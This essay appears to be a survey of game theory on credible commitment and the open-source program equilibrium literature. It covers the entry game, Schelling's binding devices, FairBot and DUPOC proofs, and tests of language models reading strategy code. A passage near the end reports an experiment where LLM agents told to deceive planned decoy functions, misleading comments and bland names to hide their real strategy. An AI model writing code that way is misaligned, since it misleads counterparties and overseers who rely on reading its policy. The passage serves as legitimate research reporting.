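# Can an AI system's complete contingent policy serve as a verifiable commitment?

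## Strategies, plans, policies and what a commitment must show

In game theory, a commitment is an arrangement that prevents or penalises a later departure from a stated course. People commit themselves with contracts, deposits, public pledges and instructions to agents. An AI system might also commit itself through its policy, the function that takes what the system has observed and returns what it does. The system's owner can store this function, copy it and give it to others to examine. If the other party to a deal could check the whole function beforehand, including its outputs in situations that nobody expects to arise, that party could rely on the system's promises and threats without trusting its character.

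The question matters because AI systems increasingly deal with firms, people and each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list problems with commitment and trust among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail, since agents that cannot commit credibly may miss bargains that would benefit them all. They also warn that the ability to commit can enable extortion and lead to mistaken commitments that cannot be undone. Some theorists think programs that can read each other already solve the problem of credible commitment, while others doubt that any agent can show its complete policy, or would prefer that agents commit to limits on their conduct.

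### The entry game

Suppose an AI system sets prices for an established seller, and another firm, the entrant, must decide whether to enter the market. If the entrant stays out, it earns 1 from its other business and the AI system earns 4. If it enters, the AI system then either accommodates it, which gives each side 2, or fights a price war, which leaves the entrant with 0 and the AI system with 1. The table lists the entrant's payoff first.

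| | AI system accommodates after entry | AI system fights after entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Entrant stays out | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

Once entry has happened, the AI system gets 1 if it fights and 2 if it doesn't. An entrant that knows the payoffs and expects the AI system to act on them will enter. But if the AI system could make the entrant believe that entry means a price war, the entrant would expect 0 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it would stay out. The AI system would then earn 4 without fighting.

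The entrant can prefer to stay out without being certain of a fight. If it assigns probability *p* to a fight, entering is worth 0 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2(1 − *p*) on average, and staying out is worth 1. The entrant therefore strictly prefers to stay out only when *p* is above one half, and it is indifferent when *p* is exactly one half.

Now suppose the AI system has faced a thousand entrants, one per period, and all of them stayed out. What should the next one conclude? A situation is on-path if it arises when everyone acts as expected, and off-path if it does not. Here the quiet market is on-path and the AI system's response to entry is off-path. Given that nobody enters, a policy of fighting produces a thousand quiet periods with certainty, and so does a policy of accommodating. The two records are identical, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes's rule leaves the next entrant's *p*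 exactly where it started. (Earlier entrants may have known something about the policy, in which case their caution is a clue. But then the information came from whatever they knew.)

Osborne (2004) also observes, in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, that a challenger that always stays out never sees what the incumbent would have done. Osborne's version of the game has slightly different payoffs. In *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook, an entrant that believes a fight is at least 50% likely stays out, and so loses its only chance to discover that it was wrong. Game theorists call a state like this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which no player observes anything that contradicts its beliefs, although its beliefs about off-path behaviour may be false.

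### Which threats are credible

A threat is credible, in the usual sense, if the player who made it would want to carry it out when the time came. Nash equilibrium, the older test of a solution, does not require this. It requires only that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The entry game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the AI system accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out and the AI system stands ready to fight. Being ready to fight does not lower the AI system's payoff in the second equilibrium, because it gets 4 in either column of the table's bottom row.

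Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test in 1965 to exclude such cases. A subgame is whatever remains of a game after some sequence of moves, and a combination of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones that play never reaches. In Osborne's notation, *O*ₕ(*s*) is the outcome that follows if the history *h* occurs and the players then stick to the strategies *s*. The combination *s*\* is subgame perfect if, for every player *i*, every history *h* at which *i* moves and every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ,

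*u*ᵢ(*O*ₕ(*s*\*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*O*ₕ(*r*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ)).

If *s*\* is "stay out, fight" and *h* is entry, the left side is the AI system's payoff from fighting, which is 1. When *r*ᵢ is accommodation, the right side is 2, so the inequality fails. That leaves only "enter, accommodate". Selten's later paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, gave the concept its present name and pointed out that a payoff table can't show which equilibria are subgame perfect, because it leaves out the order of moves.

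Repetition does not obviously make the threat credible. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a chain store with branches in many cities and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. The store gets 5 in a city without entry, 2 if it cooperates with an entrant and 0 if it fights. In the last city it has no future entrants to deter, so it cooperates if its competitor enters. Everyone can foresee that, so fighting in the second-to-last city would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier city. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store always cooperates. Osborne and Rubinstein find this hard to accept when there are many cities, since a competitor that has watched the store fight repeatedly would sensibly expect another fight. They may be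 right, but that kind of reputation requires fights that people have seen, and the AI system with a thousand quiet periods has had none.

In the entry game, the entrant can work out the AI system's off-path response from the system's interests. In other games this inference breaks down, even when all the players are rational and know each other's payoffs. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) discusses a game in which one player can either end the game at once or continue to a joint move with a second player. Someone who reasons backward from the end of the game and someone who treats an unexpected move as evidence of the mover's intentions both predict that the first player will end the game, but they disagree about what the second player would have done if the game had continued.

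### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of how to make a threat believable when it otherwise would not be. The tactic is essentially a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes any higher. At $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to them, so a seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or nothing.

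The same device works in the entry game. Suppose the AI system's operator deposits 1.5 with a third party, who keeps the money if the system accommodates an entrant. Accommodation then pays 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 while fighting still pays 1, so the threat to fight is credible. Any deposit above 1 would work. If the entrant learns of the deposit before deciding whether to enter, it stays out, and the operator gets the deposit back.

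Schelling also saw that this kind of commitment is weak, because the seller of the house can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The entry game has the same weakness. After entry, the third party receives nothing if the AI system fights, while a release would give the operator and the third party an extra 1 to share. An entrant that expects such a deal will not take the deposit seriously.

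Two of Schelling's other devices are closer to a policy. The first is a bargaining agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, where the other side can see both the instructions and their inflexibility. The second is a pledge of reputation, which works only if people can learn both what the bargainer promised and what happened in the end. Visibility is therefore part of the commitment. If an AI system irrevocably bound itself to fight but the entrant did not know, the entrant would come in anyway, and the system would earn 1 instead of 2.

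Game theory textbooks already describe a way to bind players to their strategies. To justify a payoff table for a game that unfolds over time, *Sequential Games* asks the reader to imagine that each player instructs a trustworthy agent, or writes a computer program for a machine, which then carries out the player's strategy. But no player sees anyone else's program before choosing, so the program cannot influence that choice. To serve as a commitment that deters, the program must also be verifiable, meaning that the counterparty (the person, firm or AI system deciding whether to rely on it) can check it before making that decision.

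### Strategies, plans of action and policies

What would the counterparty check? In game theory, a strategy is a complete contingent plan that gives a player's action at every point where the player could have to move, including points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A small game from Osborne shows what difference including those ruled-out points makes.

Suppose an AI system first chooses whether to stop or continue. If it stops, it gets 2 and its counterparty gets 0. If it continues, the counterparty can settle, which gives the AI system 3 and the counterparty 1, or press for more. If the counterparty presses, the AI system can either yield, which gives it 1 and the counterparty 2, or resist, which gives both 0.

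The AI system has two choices at each of two points, so it has four strategies: stop and yield, stop and resist, continue and yield, or continue and resist. The first two can never lead to different play, because the second choice doesn't come up once the system has stopped. A plan of action covers only the points that the agent's own earlier moves leave reachable, so the system has three plans: stop, continue and yield, or continue and resist.

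The extra instruction can still be useful. Osborne suggests reading it as a provision for mistakes: the system means to stop, but will yield if it continues by accident. This matters in practice for software that sometimes does what nobody intended. The instruction also bears on whether stopping is sensible. If the counterparty expects the system to yield, it will press, so continuing will bring the system only 1 and stopping for 2 is right. If the counterparty is sure that the system would resist, it will settle, so continuing will bring 3 and stopping is an error. *Sequential Games* avoids the name "plan of action" partly because a planner who works backwards has to settle the later choice before the earlier one. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, goes further and argues that an equilibrium strategy includes both the plan and the considerations that make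 it optimal.

A counterparty can reach some off-path points by its own move, which distinguishes them from points that an agent rules out for itself. Deterrence works through the points that the counterparty can reach. In the entry game, the price war is off-path, but the entrant can bring it about at any time by entering. The AI system's response to entry therefore belongs to its plan of action as well as to its strategy.

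An agent can also commit to less than either by adopting a partial plan, which fixes some choices and leaves the others open. If the AI system in the second game binds itself to resist when pressed, but makes no commitment about whether it will continue, two of its four strategies remain possible. People mostly plan this way, and the philosopher Michael Bratman has criticised the model of action behind game theory for neglecting the role of plans and intentions. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, replies that the concept of a strategy is enough for ideal agents. He accepts that plans have a key role for agents with limited reasoning abilities, because for them constructing the decision problem matters as much as finding the best move in it.

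An AI system's policy is the function from what the system has observed to what it does, or to the probabilities of what it does. It resembles a strategy, but it assigns outputs to inputs rather than actions to points in a game, so the system treats two situations that look the same to it in the same way, however much they differ in fact. A policy also has an output for inputs that its own behaviour would never produce, so it specifies at least as much as a full strategy. A policy may also be random. If the policy is to fight entry with probability 0.6, the entrant expects a payoff of 0.8 from entering and stays out.

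Most current AI systems run on a learned policy, which exists as network weights and not as written rules. Even so, a claim about what a player would do off-path, in a situation that is never reached, has a clearer meaning for a fixed policy than for a person. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* gives several possible meanings for a choice attributed to a player who never gets to move: a plan the player made beforehand, a fact about what the player would do, or merely what the opponents believe. With a fixed policy, there is at least a definite fact about what output, or what probabilities, the function would return for the input it would receive in that situation.

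### Four things to verify

The entrant also needs to know what the policy contains, specifically whether it prescribes a price war after entry. The quiet record doesn't show this, so the entrant must learn it from the policy itself or from some test of it.

It must also know that neither the AI system nor its operator can change the policy. The incentive to change it arises after entry, when the commitment matters. Before entry, the policy of fighting is worth 4 to the AI system, but after entry, switching to accommodation raises its payoff from 1 to 2.

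An operator could also show the entrant a policy of fighting, leave that policy unchanged, and then run a different one when the time comes to set prices. The entrant could not detect the switch by inspecting the policy, because nothing in it shows whether the machine that sets the prices is running it.

Finally, the stated policy may not clearly cover the case at hand. Suppose the operator describes it as "fight any new seller", and the entrant buys a small shop that has traded in the market for years. It is unclear whether that counts as entry. Schelling noticed that bargainers use such ambiguities to loosen each other's commitments. For instance, they may show that a term like "productivity" has several meanings, so that nobody can say for certain whether the committed party has kept its word. The underlying function will return some output for the purchased shop, but the entrant may have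 relied on the ambiguous description.

A check can succeed on three of these points and still leave the entrant badly informed. Suppose the entrant is 80% confident that the policy contains the price war, 80% confident that nobody can change the policy if it does, and 80% confident of each remaining point given the earlier ones. Suppose also that it expects accommodation if any of the four fails. Its chance of a fight is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Entering has an expected payoff of about 1.18, compared with 1 for staying out, so the commitment fails to deter it. To keep the entrant out, its confidence in each of the four points would have to be above roughly 84%.

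### How many contingencies there are

*Sequential Games* counts a player's strategies by multiplying the numbers of actions available at each decision point. With *k* points and two actions at each, a player has 2ᵏ strategies, so ten points give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Writing down one strategy takes only *k* entries, but a check has to distinguish among all 2ᵏ strategies if the counterparty starts with no idea which one it faces.

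For a language model, even the single list is too long to write out. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long. Most of them are gibberish, but the policy has an output for each one. A machine that examined a billion prompts a second would need more than 10⁴⁹⁸³ years to get through them. If each prompt required only a choice between two actions, *k* would be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the number of possible policies would be 2 raised to that power.

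These figures rule out checking a policy case by case, but other ways of checking it may still be possible, because a policy can be far shorter than the table of its outputs. "Fight after any entry" has only four words, but it specifies the response to every entry in every possible history of the market. A learned policy is also compact, since its weights fit in a file, but unlike the four-word rule, the file doesn't let a reader see what the system will do after entry.

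## The view that a readable program is its own commitment

Source code can show a policy that is hidden in a file of weights. Suppose the AI system in the entry game sets prices by running a short program that contains the line "if the entrant enters, fight". An entrant can read that line even if no one has ever entered, so the lack of past fights over the thousand quiet periods isn't a problem. After entry, the program runs the line without reevaluating its options. On this view, a program that can be read in advance and runs as written is a commitment, provided that the code the entrant reads is the code that runs.

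*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when the game theorist Ken Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game. Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates in it, but never with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and called the solution a program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs that can read one another, where no player gains by submitting a different program.

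### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table uses the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and lists player A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. If they play once and choose their actions directly, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

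Now let each player submit a program instead. Each program receives the text of the other as input and returns an action. The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all arrived at is very short: if the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. (Programmers have a standard trick, quining, that gives a program access to its own text.)

Suppose B submits this program. If A submits the same text, both programs cooperate and A gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and the most A can get is 1. So A does best by submitting the same text. The same reasoning applies to B, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

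When both players submit the copy, the instruction to defect never runs. But if B removed it, B's program would cooperate with everyone, and A could get 5 instead of 3 by switching from the copy to an unconditional defector. With the instruction in place, that switch reduces A's payoff from 3 to 1. Someone who saw only a record of play between two copies couldn't tell whether the instruction was there, but anyone who reads the program can.

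Even a person could credibly threaten to defect against a defector, because defecting is the better reply. The promise to cooperate needs the program to be credible. Once A is certain to cooperate, B could get 5 by defecting, and a person might well do that. In the entry game, nobody would believe the threat to fight without the program. Selten's test of credibility excludes neither the promise nor the threat, because it applies to points where a player still has a choice, and the owners have none after they submit their programs.

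### The folk theorem for programs

Exact copies can support much more than cooperation in one game. A folk theorem, in game theory, is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, and Tennenholtz proved one for programs. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it, a program equilibrium can achieve a list of payoffs, one for each player, if and only if the list is feasible and individually rational. (The theorem also restricts the programs so that they always halt.) Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, which the players may randomise independently, produces them on average. They are individually rational if every player *i* gets a payoff *v*ᵢ with

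*v*ᵢ ≥ min over *s*₋ᵢ of max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*₋ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

The right side is player *i*'s minimax payoff, which is what *i* gets from its best action *a*ᵢ when the others choose their strategies *s*₋ᵢ to make that payoff as low as possible. To reach the target payoffs, each program checks whether the others are the expected programs and plays its part if they are. If one program is not the expected one, the rest hold its owner to the minimax payoff.

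In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, so payoffs of 3 each and 1 each are both achievable. Some unequal outcomes are too. Suppose A's program always cooperates with the expected partner, while B's cooperates only half the time. A then averages 1.5 and B averages 4. Any other program would get A at most 1, so A has no reason to switch. A can also read the probability of one half in B's program, which it could otherwise only estimate from many rounds of play.

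The theorem allows more than one outcome in the entry game. The entrant's minimax payoff is 1 and the AI system's is 2. If the entrant stays out, they get 1 and 4. If the entrant enters and the AI system accommodates, they get 2 each. Both outcomes give each player at least its minimax payoff, so the theorem allows both. If the AI system's operator submits a program that always fights, the entrant's best reply is to stay out. But if the entrant submits a program that always enters, the AI system's best reply is to accommodate. Readable code makes commitments believable on both sides, and the theorem doesn't determine whose commitment prevails.

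Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published a more abstract version in 2010, in which players choose "commitment devices" that need not be computer programs. Each device selects an action according to which devices the other players have chosen (DiGiovanni and Clifton, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, 2023). For instance, a device can commit to a target action if the other devices do the same, and to a punishment if they don't. This gives another folk theorem. According to Critch, Dennis and Russell (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022), Kalai and co-authors mainly had human institutions in mind, such as firms in price competition or parties to a legal contract. A familiar example is a shop's promise to match any competitor's lower price.

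Opening a policy to inspection can also give away secrets, and DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the theory to cover this. In their example, two countries are close to war over some territory. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other could then attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens. Their devices also make disclosure conditional, so that a country opens up only if the other country's device commits that country to the agreed outcome. With such devices, every feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could get under punishment becomes an equilibrium, including all the efficient ones.

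### Why exact matching is brittle

The exact-copy program defects against nearly every program that would have cooperated with it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that adding a comment breaks the match, although comments don't change what a program does. Two programs with the same logic, one in C++ and the other in Python, defect against each other and get 1 each. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into groups that defect against each other.

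An owner could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and the program still couldn't evaluate a text that wasn't on the list. DiGiovanni and Clifton report that Peters and Szentes (2012) similarly criticized the devices in Kalai and co-authors' theorem for cooperating only with the exact devices that the equilibrium prescribes.

Exact matching also establishes only that two texts are the same, so in a sense it never examines a policy. The owners have to work out what the text does. This makes exact matching not much help to a counterparty that wants to know whether an unfamiliar system will keep its commitments.

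### Cooperating on proof

A better program would check what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Their FairBot can search proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch and colleagues use a version that limits proofs to *k* characters and call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

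DUPOC reads the opponent's source code, then goes through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order. It uses a proof checker to test whether each string is a valid proof, in a fixed formal system, that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC. If it finds such a proof, DUPOC cooperates; otherwise it defects.

No opponent can exploit this program as long as the formal system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it never gets 0. But if *k*, the limit on proof length, is 10 characters, DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof that the program cooperates is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, the proof fits easily.

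When DUPOC meets its own copy, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. Each program cooperates only if it proves that the other will, so it might seem that both searches must end without a proof and both programs must defect. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, about 95% predicted defection.

### The bounded Löb argument

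The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can also prove *P* itself. So a trustworthy system can prove that conditional only for statements it can prove, although one would expect it to be able to do so for every statement. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that if *P* is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

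Two FairBots cooperate with each other. To prove this, let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". By the design of the programs, a proof of *A* makes *B* true and a proof of *B* makes *A* true. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so it makes both true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove "if '*A* and *B*' has a proof, then *A* and *B*". By Löb's theorem, it then proves "*A* and *B*", so both programs cooperate.

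DUPOC needs a version that keeps track of lengths, which Critch proved in 2016. Write □ₖ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be the statement that DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with its copy. From the code alone, the system can prove

□ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*),

because if there is a proof within the limit, the search finds it and the program cooperates. The bounded theorem says that when a system proves such a conditional for all large *k*, there is some threshold above which it proves *p*(*k*) outright. The proof uses a second, smaller limit that still grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. The square root of *k* will do.

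1. A standard construction in logic supplies a sentence *ψ*(*k*) that is equivalent to "if *ψ*(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then *p*(*k*)".
2. Suppose *ψ*(*k*) does have a proof that short. The system can check the proof and so establish that it exists. Together with *ψ*(*k*), this yields a proof of *p*(*k*), and for large *k* its total length is still below *k*. By the conditional above, *p*(*k*) is then true.
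3. Step 2 has shown that if *ψ*(*k*) has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then *p*(*k*). But that is what *ψ*(*k*) states. So the system has proved *ψ*(*k*), for all large *k* at once, and this general proof has some fixed length.
4. To apply the general proof to a particular *k*, one has to write *k* down, which takes about log *k* characters. For large *k* the result is shorter than √*k*. So *ψ*(*k*) does have a short proof, and by step 2, *p*(*k*) is true.

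The proof avoids an infinite regress by treating the two programs' dependence on each other as a whole, rather than tracing it back and forth between them. Its length grows like log *k* while the limit on proof length grows like *k*, so the proof fits within the limit when *k* is large enough.

The programs need not be identical, and may have different authors, programming languages and limits. Critch shows that any two programs cooperate, once their limits are large enough, if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within a suitable length, that the other does. The argument also allows some randomness, which is useful because an AI system's policy may be random. Critch and colleagues show that if each program cooperates with probability *q* after proving that the other cooperates with at least probability *q*, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or at least 0.8 when *q*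 = 0.9.

### Reading the branches that never run

DUPOC checks only what its opponent does against DUPOC. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 3, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues built PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

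The second proof is about how PrudentBot's opponent would respond to an unconditional defector, even though none is in the game and the opponent may never meet one. PrudentBot can condition on that response because it is in the opponent's code. This is perhaps the best illustration of the view's promise, since PrudentBot treats its opponent differently because of a branch the opponent may never use.

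Someone can read a program, however, and still fail to predict what it will do. Critch and colleagues also study DUPOC's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. For large *k*, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC and never takes advantage of a cooperator. The bounded theorem applies to them just as it does to DUPOC, but here the self-fulfilling statement is "they defect".

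Some of these matches remained unsolved until this year. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory of length-limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. One result is that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

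Duclaux and colleagues also found a difficulty that bears on unused branches. In an instruction of the form "search for a proof; if there is one, do this; otherwise, do that", the "otherwise" part runs only when the search fails, and proving that a search will fail can take a long proof. Consider a program that searches, up to *k* characters, for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. A sound system can't contain a proof that short, because the program would find it and cooperate, making the proved statement false. So the search fails and the program defects. If *k* characters were always enough to prove what a program does after a search of length *k* fails, there would be a proof within the limit that this program defects, and the search would have found it. So a proof of what a program does after a failed search must sometimes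 be longer than the search limit.

This affects programs that cooperate. One of Duclaux and colleagues' examples cooperates with everybody except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and otherwise cooperates. Because its cooperation with DUPOC is in that "otherwise" branch, DUPOC can verify it only with a proof that the other program's search fails. Whether such a proof fits within DUPOC's limit depends on an open problem about the lengths of proofs. If none fits, DUPOC defects against a program that was going to cooperate.

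### Running the other program instead

An agent could skip the proofs and run its opponent's code to see what it does. If both agents do this, each simulation starts another one and the process never ends. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

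Suppose *ε* is 0.05 and two such programs meet. Each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain has 20 levels on average. The program at the bottom cooperates and each one above copies the one below, so both programs cooperate every time. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates outright, and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. But because the program sometimes cooperates outright, its owner sometimes gets 0, which DUPOC's owner never does.

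According to Cooper and colleagues, the program is easy to write and works even on opponents that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks, for which proofs may be impossible to find. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that simulation-based and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other, so the owners don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

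The basic version fails with three players because each program has two others to simulate. At *ε* = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which the programs use to place each simulated program at an earlier step of an imaginary repeated game. This recovers nearly the whole folk theorem. They also prove that without the shared numbers, simulation-based programs can't achieve everything that exact matching can.

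Even ignoring the compute required, an agent learns less from simulating its opponent than from reading the opponent's source code. A simulation shows only what the opponent will do when it faces that agent. That is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but PrudentBot's second test would require another simulation, of the opponent against a defector, and each further contingency would require one more.

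### The objection from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem seems to threaten this view. It says that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Fights after entry" and "cooperates with me" are both properties that the theorem covers. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list the theorem and the brittleness of exact matching among the practical hurdles for program equilibrium.

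But the theorem only rules out a method that is right about every program. A counterparty only needs to be right about the programs it accepts, and it can reject the rest. DUPOC already does this by defecting if its search ends without a proof, whether the opponent was hostile or merely hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues accept that cooperative programs made of "spaghetti code" therefore go unrewarded. They regard this as a benefit because it gives owners a reason to write programs that others can verify.

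The reply is stronger if the program's operator supplies the proof. DUPOC's alphabetical search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, so no real computer could run it at useful lengths. Checking a given proof is much faster. Critch and colleagues observe that if the search happened to begin with the right string, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. An operator who wants to deter entrants could therefore publish the pricing program with a proof that it fights entry, and the entrant would only have to check the proof.

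Another way round the theorem is to test for a simpler property. The programs in Cooper and colleagues' paper need to determine whether a simulated program's output depends on its private random numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general. So they check whether the simulated program reads the part of memory that holds those numbers. This check sometimes penalises a harmless program that reads the numbers and ignores them, but it catches every program whose output depends on them.

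I think it is fair to say that Rice's theorem fails as an objection in principle.

Honest owners who can't produce a proof still lose out. Two programs that would have cooperated but can't prove it get 1 each instead of 3. A proof also covers only the statement it proves. An entrant with a proof that the program fights after entry still doesn't know what the program does when a supplier raises prices.

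### Language models as readers

Most code comes without proofs, so in practice someone has to read it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing Python library, averaging 76 lines each. Given the code of one strategy, a model had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner checked the predictions by running the strategies.

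A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so the test used three versions of the code: the original, one without comments and with meaningless class names, and one in which every name was a random string. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the two reasoning models in the test, and for the three other models with the highest average scores when they reasoned step by step before answering.

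| Model | Original | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |

The disguises made little difference, which suggests that the models were following the logic rather than relying on the labels. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. They made more mistakes on the 85 strategies that involve chance, though some of these may not have been real mistakes. A strategy that defects with probability 5% in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting about 60% of the time, so if the correct answer was taken from a single run, it depended partly on luck.

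The larger problem is that the question covers only one contingency, ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. Before its tenth move, a strategy could have faced 1,023 sequences of opponent's moves (one before the first round, two before the second, and so on up to 512), and the test involves ten of them. If the strategy also has to provide for its own mistakes, there are 349,525 possible histories. Tit-for-tat, which answers a defection with a defection, gets the same label as a program that always cooperates. A would-be defector wants to know which of the two it faces, but the benchmark doesn't test this. A score of 88% is therefore good evidence that models can trace code along a given path, but weak evidence that they can assess a whole policy.

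### Programs by agents told to deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and between stages the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead the opponent where it helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code. GPT-4o classified the results. The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

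One of these agents was playing the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Its written plan was to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while hiding that it was doing so. The agent planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing the nearest coin but never decided a move. It also planned to write comments describing the real method as a slightly improved version of that rule, and to give the functions that did the predicting bland names.

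The program that followed was less deceptive than the plan. It has no decoy and, as the coding instructions required, no comments, and its prediction of the opponent's move is easy to see in a short loop. The deceptive agents also didn't substantially outscore their opponents overall. But the plan shows how an unused branch could mislead a reader, since anyone who took the decoy at face value would have been wrong about the policy. A program like DUPOC would be safe from this trick, because a function that never affects the move contributes nothing to a proof about the move.

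The agents' programs also read the opponent's code less than one might expect from the theory. They analysed it most in the first stage, and much less afterwards. By then the agents were adapting to what they had seen in earlier stages, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs that respond to the history of play.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser test than exact matching. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote their programs independently and played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round of mutual cooperation. So independently written programs can cooperate even when they aren't exact copies. However, both agents were told to look for similarity, and the prompt suggested crude clues that an adversary could easily plant,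 such as how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the code.

### Policies written in reply to policies

In Lin and colleagues' method, a language model (o4-mini) reads the source code of the other agent's policy and writes a policy in response. The model revises its policy using error messages and the scores from trial games, and then the other agent takes its turn. The finished policy doesn't read the opponent's code while it plays, because the model has already taken that code into account.

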